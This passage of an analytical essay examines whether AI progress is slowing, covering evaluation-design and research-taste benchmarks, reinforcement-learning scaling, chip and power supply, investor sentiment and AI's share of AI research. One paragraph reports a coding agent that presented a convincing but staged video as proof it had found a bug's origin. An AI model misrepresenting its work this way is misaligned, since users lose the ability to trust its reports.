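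Models' ability on these tasks is still low, but it has improved noticeably. A year earlier, METR had rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar". Designs from the best newer models, including Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar", though METR would still not use them. Margondai and colleagues found that once models start catching up with experts on a well-defined task, they usually go from far below the experts to level with them in one to two years. Evaluation design could follow the same course, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a rate. Faisal adds that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, and quotes METR's Matt Putz, who calls such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

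In an earlier test, an otherwise very capable model showed poor judgment. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

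Choosing between research proposals seems to be harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with experts' on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored near chance (50%), and one scored below it.

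This doesn't show that models have become worse. With 92 pairs, guessing scores between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so the best score in August was barely distinguishable from luck. Humans scored 77%, far outside that range. The safest conclusion is that models were poor at this in August and that three months of rapid progress elsewhere brought no visible improvement.

### Learning from experience

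Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve with practice, as people do at work, by having them repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated board game. In July 2026, Epoch AI found little evidence that the models learned from earlier attempts.

One likely reason is that a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. A model can keep notes or reread a record of past games, but playing doesn't change its weights. Margondai and colleagues point out that models trained on one thing after another tend to lose what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This makes it hard to fix the problem by updating the weights after each task. Models also need far more examples than people do. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while companies train language models on thousands of times as many.

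The July result may already be out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in November shows that a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it. Improving over many long games is a different skill because the model has to decide which lessons to keep, though better note-taking could help. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a failure is evidence only about the model tested and when it was tested.

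### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning works especially well on checkable tasks, whose results software can quickly mark right or wrong. Programming and mathematics have many such tasks. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to repair a program and 4 pass the tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25. A common form of the method subtracts this average from each result, so each pass gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. The tests may take only seconds, so a company can repeat this millions of times.

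A new research direction may take months to prove good or bad, so nobody can score it millions of times. Companies can ask people or another model to guess how good it is, but their guesses are noisy. If a grader picks the better of two proposals with probability q, the number of independent judgments needed to tell them apart with a given confidence is proportional to

4q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

A grader that is right 60% of the time, like the best model on TASTE, needs about ten times as many judgments to be equally reliable as one that is right 77% of the time, like the human experts. At 50%, no number of judgments is enough. AI judgments are cheap, so the extra ones might be acceptable if the errors were random, but a model asked the same question repeatedly tends to make the same mistake. Training another model on those judgments teaches it to repeat the mistake.

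### What checkability does not explain

Checkability does not fully explain where models are strong or weak, because the results do not divide neatly between work that software can score and work that people have to score.

| | Strong results or fast gains | Weak results |
|---|---|---|
| Software can score the work | programming, mathematics, cybersecurity | improving at a board game (July 2026), using a computer by sight (January 2026) |
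| People have to judge the work | freelance projects, 3D models, small games | designing evaluations, rating arguments, choosing research proposals |

The top right of the table shows that a clear score isn't enough. A game has definite rules and results, but models still failed to improve by playing. A program can easily check whether a form has been filled in correctly, but METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Speed is also easy to measure, yet Theo Browne's compiler was 56% slower after GPT-6.2 Astra's week of work, in which the model spent its effort on the wrong goal. So even with a clear score, a model can fail because it can't see well, can't remember or doesn't work on the right thing.

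The Remote Labor Index is the strongest evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, even though people judge every project. Willison's games are also evidence against it, since no program can score how fun a game is.

Training on tasks that can be checked automatically could still have caused some of these gains indirectly. A model that has learned to write and test code can use code to build a 3D scene, edit a video or analyse a client's data. Human judges can also compare two finished designs fairly quickly, so companies can train models on the judges' preferences even where no automatic test exists.

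Another explanation is that freelance clients choose the goal themselves. They say what they want, supply the materials and can recognise a good result. In METR's evaluation-design task and in TASTE, much of the work is deciding what would be valuable. Mythos 5 had trouble choosing a measure of success, and Willison concludes that Fable 5.2 can build any software that a person can imagine "and then clearly describe". The newsletter Understanding AI notes that benchmark tasks usually have both a clear description and an easy check, so we can't tell from high scores which of the two a model depends on. The Remote Labor Index separates them to some extent, and its results suggest that a clear description matters at least as much as an automatic check.

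This explanation also has a weak point. Opus 5.5 could act on an instruction to make a game more fun, even though that instruction is vague. It could play the game repeatedly and observe the results, whereas nobody can try out a research programme overnight. Quick feedback during the work may therefore partly make up for a vague goal.

The divide may also help explain the gap Naam found between forecasts and companies' internal data on real research tasks. Faisal reports that, according to Naam, this gap has roughly tripled since June. If so, the newest models are improving much faster on well-defined work than on the rest. People could reasonably see rapid or fairly slow progress in the same months, depending on which figures they use.

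### How two users can disagree about the same model

Two people can also reach opposite conclusions about a model that succeeds equally often for both. Suppose a programmer and a market analyst each need an hour for a task. The programmer can check the model's work in 3 minutes with automatic tests, while the analyst needs 45 minutes to read the sources behind a report. Three successive models complete 12%, 36% and 82% of the tasks for both people, as in the 20-step example.

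| Model's success rate | Programmer's average time | Analyst's average time |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 12% | 56 minutes | 98 minutes |
| 36% | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 82% | 14 minutes | 56 minutes |

The programmer benefits from every release, while the analyst does better without the first two models and saves only 4 minutes with the third. The analyst may reasonably say that little has changed, even though the model completes nearly seven times as many tasks as before. In practice the gap between the two users is often larger, because reinforcement learning has probably raised success rates more for the programmer's kind of work. Easy questions can also hide progress, because a user whose old model was nearly always right will notice little improvement.

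Even people who like AI tools spend time checking the output. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time on this checking.

Some users can make their own work easier to check. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes how Luu asked an OpenAI model in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. The model named one and produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. But the video came from an artificial setup built to show the bug, which Luu discovered only by repeating the test by hand. Luu, who had spent ten years at a company with very thorough automatic testing, built similar checks around the agents and started using them more. One of the resulting systems turns customers' support requests into proposed repairs. People still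 review each repair, and so far they know of no case in which the system "fixed" a bug that didn't exist.

When no test can settle how good a model's work is, a user's judgment of it also depends on their preferences. Willison writes that Fable 5.2 has taste "that almost exactly matches my own", which helps explain why he gets so much done with it. Someone with different taste could get equally competent work from the same model and spend hours rewriting it.

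## Whether the inputs to progress are running out

Phones stopped changing much partly because a much larger phone wouldn't fit in a pocket and most people can't see the extra pixels of a sharper screen. AI models don't have these physical limits, but companies need computing power, money and research to improve them. If any of these has been growing at a rate that can't last, progress could slow soon, even though test scores don't yet show a slowdown.

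### Why steady gains need exponential growth in computing

When researchers plot a model's score against the computing power behind it, the points usually form a straight line only if the computing axis is logarithmic. Over a wide middle range, roughly

score = a + b · log₁₀ C,

where C is the amount of computing and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase adds. Going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. A company that adds the same number of chips each year therefore gains less every year, and has to multiply its computing to keep the same pace. One reason is that a model learns common patterns early because it meets them constantly. The patterns it still has to learn are rarer, so it needs far more text or practice to meet them often enough.

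The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 increased pretraining computation about a hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. If growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, it would take about five years.

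Better training methods can make up for some of this because they get the same result with less computing. Progress therefore depends on the growth in computing multiplied by the growth in efficiency. The next table uses two illustrative assumptions, that efficiency triples each year and that the current combined growth produces the 14 points a year seen on Epoch AI's index.

| Computing, growth a year | Efficiency, growth a year | Combined growth | Index points a year |
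|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 14 |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 10.4 |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | 7.8 |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 4.2 |

Even in the third row, models improve faster than the 6 points a year that non-reasoning models gained after GPT-4. In the last row, they improve more slowly than that. The last row matters because researchers need computing power to find better methods, so a shortage of chips would probably slow efficiency gains as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

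### How fast the supply of computing is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October estimate by Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

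Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's weights and stored data about the text so far from memory. During long agent sessions, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, and newer chips have improved more at moving data than at arithmetic. The added capacity mainly helps companies serve customers, but it also speeds up reinforcement learning, because running the model takes up much of that training.

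Demand seems to be growing faster still. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple each year. Epoch AI expected the price of frontier models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. Developers have since moved much of their traffic to cheaper models, although that could have happened without a shortage.

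Leading AI companies have so far avoided much of the squeeze by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing capacity then in operation, and that the five largest frontier developers probably used less than half.

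OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their share of the world's computing forever. If they start with 20% at the end of 2025 and quadruple their computing every year while the world total grows 2.6-fold a year, they reach 80% in early 2029, a little over three years later. After that, their computing can grow only slightly faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI made a similar calculation in which the world total triples each year and the two companies take almost five years to reach 80%.

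Epoch AI does not expect progress to halt at that point, because chips would still improve and companies could keep training new models with the computing power they had. But it calls the current growth in computing power unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

Of the inputs to AI progress, electricity is the most like a physical limit on a phone. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure is enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. Even reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. More efficient chips get more computing from each gigawatt, so growth in computing doesn't slow as much as growth in power.

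### The cheap increases in reinforcement learning

Companies were able to greatly increase reinforcement learning after 2024 because the first reasoning models used so little of it. Ord argues that they have used up most of the increases that add little to total computation. If reinforcement learning uses R times as much computation as pretraining, the total is (1 + R) times the computation of pretraining alone. In the table, R starts at 1% and increases tenfold at each step.

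| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Total training computation | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

For a company that starts at 1%, the first two tenfold increases together do not quite double the total. The third multiplies it by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten.

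If its training budget grew fivefold a year, a company could still afford the third increase after about 13 months and the fourth about 17 months after that. Growth would be much slower than before. Ord estimates that OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and that GPT-5's results fit another tenfold increase. Those three models came out at four-month intervals.

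Ord also thinks each increase in reinforcement learning brings little. In OpenAI's charts for o1, giving the model 100 times as much computation per answer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. From this and other estimates, Ord concludes that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much.

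Ord estimated that by November 2025 companies had already achieved an increase of that size while at most doubling their total training cost. A second increase would cost about a million times as much as all current training. Ord expected perhaps "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 before cheap growth ended.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the estimate depends on a few points in charts whose computing figures OpenAI had removed. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. In one study, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in computing as a common older method, though at a much smaller scale. If companies have made similar improvements since o3, a GPT-sized gain could need far less than a millionfold increase. Doubling the gain from each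 tenfold increase would be enough to reduce the requirement to a thousandfold.

The two sides also disagree about running costs. Ord points out that longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas a company pays for training only once. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Existing abilities therefore become cheap quickly, but a company extending the frontier still has to pay the high initial price.

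### How large the share is now

Leading companies don't publish how much computation they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders have only scattered evidence. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, described the amount as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from that ratio.

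At least one company has used more computation to train a model after pretraining than to pretrain it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a programming model that used the same pretrained model as the previous version but 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Its programming scores still rose. Cursor judged the gains mainly on an internal test of programming, a field that suits reinforcement learning, and the company has an interest in presenting its method as successful. Still, the example shows that gains don't suddenly stop once later training uses as much computation as pretraining.

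If the largest companies reached equality around the end of 2025, Ord's argument implies that their progress should have slowed noticeably during 2026, unless something else made up for it. The scores show no such slowdown. In November, METR's time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Epoch AI notes that this score is higher than the trend before Astra predicted, but is only one data point.

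Ord could still be right about the limit, because companies may have spent 2026 on the last increases they can afford. They have also returned to pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved them only through later training. By early 2026 it had fixed its problems with pretraining. A larger pretrained model also makes room for more reinforcement learning. If pretraining grows tenfold while reinforcement learning stays the same, reinforcement learning falls from 100% of pretraining to 10%, and increasing it tenfold then less than doubles the new total. But the company has to pay for the larger pretraining run first, so its total budget is ultimately the limit.

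### Whether investors will keep paying

Budgets looked less secure by the end of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). The Nasdaq had not recovered by 4 December, when it closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026).

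A fall in share prices doesn't directly stop construction. The large cloud companies pay for much of it from their profits, and they have already ordered many of the chips due in the next few quarters. Companies that need outside money are more exposed. If a company's shares fall by 25%, it has to sell a third more of them to raise the same amount, and lenders may ask for higher interest. OpenAI still makes large operating losses, so it depends on outside money far more than Google does.

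Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. That spending was growing by about 70% a year and already took up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

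Chips give about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so the industry would have to spend about 3.1 times as much each year to quadruple the computing power it buys annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend more than $9 trillion in 2029, equal to 8–9% of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

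The table covers a less extreme case, in which spending merely stops growing. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the computing power sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, that chips keep improving by 30% a year, and that nobody retires old chips.

| Spending on AI chips | Total capacity, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
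| Stays flat | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 3 times |

Computing capacity would keep growing even if spending halved, because most existing chips are less than a year old and another large batch arrives every quarter. Over three years, flat spending would provide about 60% as much growth in computing as the old trend, measured on a logarithmic scale, and halved spending about 40%. A crash would therefore slow progress over several years rather than end it in one. A weaker company might still have to cancel a training run much sooner.

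### What AI contributes to AI research

Unlike phones, AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. According to an Anthropic report cited by 凤凰网, Claude could lead under 1% of the company's AI research and development on its own in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as human researchers.

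Working time says little about how much faster the whole job goes. If AI makes a fraction f of a job s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for deciding what to test and interpreting the results. AI makes the coding ten times as fast, so it now takes half a day. The project takes five and a half days instead of ten, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast.

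| Share of the work sped up | Whole job, if that part is 10 times as fast | Whole job, if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If AI helped only with the work it could lead, Anthropic's August share would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Unless that estimate is too high, Claude must also help a lot with work that people still lead.

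The table also shows why people can disagree about what comes next. Speeding up half the work brings only a modest gain, but automating the last part brings a very large one. If the remaining work is mostly judgment, where models are still weak, that last part could also take the longest to automate.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. To estimate what this means for research, economists would treat code and other work as two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights,

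output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

If the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher. Research also depends on computing for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than that. If labour has a weight of 55% and computing 45%, progress is 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

Those figures assume that each new line is worth as much as an old one. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. People also ask AI for charts, tests and small tools that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. The right-hand column below removes the extra length and then counts only half of the remaining code as useful, though the one-half figure is a guess.

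| | Every line counts fully | Longer and low-value code removed |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code per person | 8 times | 2.2 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Pace of progress | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

The weight on labour matters just as much. In April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated in an informal survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic still thought its overall progress had sped up less than twofold, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what staff reported. This implies a weight on labour of only about 19%. With the 55% used above, a 3.5-fold productivity gain would be enough to double progress.

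The same productivity gain can speed up progress slightly or dramatically, depending on how well extra research work can make up for a lack of chips. Researchers with few chips can design experiments that need less computing power or choose them more carefully, but they still have to test many ideas at full scale. Nobody outside the companies has good data on how far research work can replace chips.

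### A forecast of full automation in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, expects the remaining bottlenecks to be overcome soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

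The forecast moved sharply because of METR's study of Anthropic. From that study they derive a 1.7-fold speedup attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast in the group had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in models' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to work on, gives July or September 2027.
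- Extending Anthropic's figures on automated work gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median of February 2027.

Anthropic's figures show how much these results depend on extrapolation. From May to August, the share of work Claude could lead grew by almost five percentage points a month. At that rate it would reach 100% around the end of 2027. But AI usually takes over the easiest work first, and four months of data can't show whether Claude's share will keep growing at the same pace. The methods also share inputs, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

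### Why the feedback may be too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI but calculates that the feedback would need to be roughly 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself. A simple sum shows what this means. Suppose one improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a second improvement r times as large. The second produces a third, r² times as large as the first, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

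1 + r + r² + ... = 1 / (1 − r).

If the feedback needs to be 5–10 times as strong for r to reach 1, r is now between 0.1 and 0.2. The later rounds together then add only 11–25% to the first improvement. At r = 1 the improvements stop shrinking, and above 1 each is larger than the last. Naam uses a more detailed model but makes the same distinction between AI that helps with research and AI whose help keeps multiplying.

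Naam argues that the feedback is weak because each advance makes the next one harder to find, and keeping up the pace already takes exponentially more resources. On this view, companies may need better AI researchers just to maintain the current trend. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

A 1.7-fold speedup doesn't settle the dispute, because a large gain can still fade as problems get harder. Naam's September article also came out before METR's study. Lifland and colleagues expect the speedup to keep growing through 2027, but if feedback is weak, it should stay level or shrink unless companies keep adding resources. Claude Fable 5.2's high score fits Lifland and colleagues' forecast a little better, but a larger model or a longer training run could explain it just as well.

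### Which limit would come first

The *International AI Safety Report* lists shortages of data or energy as possible causes of slower progress by 2030. Both could matter, but money may become scarce sooner. Companies have partly got around the shortage of text through reinforcement learning, and their electricity supply was still growing quickly when last measured. But investors would have to accept sharply rising costs every year, and some were already selling their shares in November.

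The order depends on which account of progress is right:

| Account | Limit that would come first | When it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Models are a mature product | cheap increases in reinforcement learning | during 2026 |
| Frequent releases hide fast progress | the frontier companies' share of the world's chips | around 2029 |
| Progress comes in bursts | the current training method | whenever no new method is ready |
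| Most users stop noticing | income from the strongest models | as soon as customers settle for cheaper ones |
| AI takes over AI research | computing for experiments | as research work becomes abundant |

The first date has nearly passed without a visible slowdown. The limit in the fourth row could arrive sooner, even if models keep improving. If customers pay less for the newest model because an older one is good enough, AI companies earn less from each advance while the next one gets more expensive. This risk is real because businesses prefer cheaper models, although their total spending on AI was still at a record in October.

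The last row implies that if AI made research work almost free, chips would become more valuable, because each one could test ideas from many more researchers. Investors might then pay for growth in computing that looks unaffordable now. If the feedback is as weak as Naam thinks, they would have less reason to, and the outcomes in the slow rows of this section's first table would become more likely.

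A shortage of money should show up in the companies' spending before it shows up in test scores, because models released in the next few months will run on chips already paid for. In the third quarter, Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Those figures predate the November sell-off.
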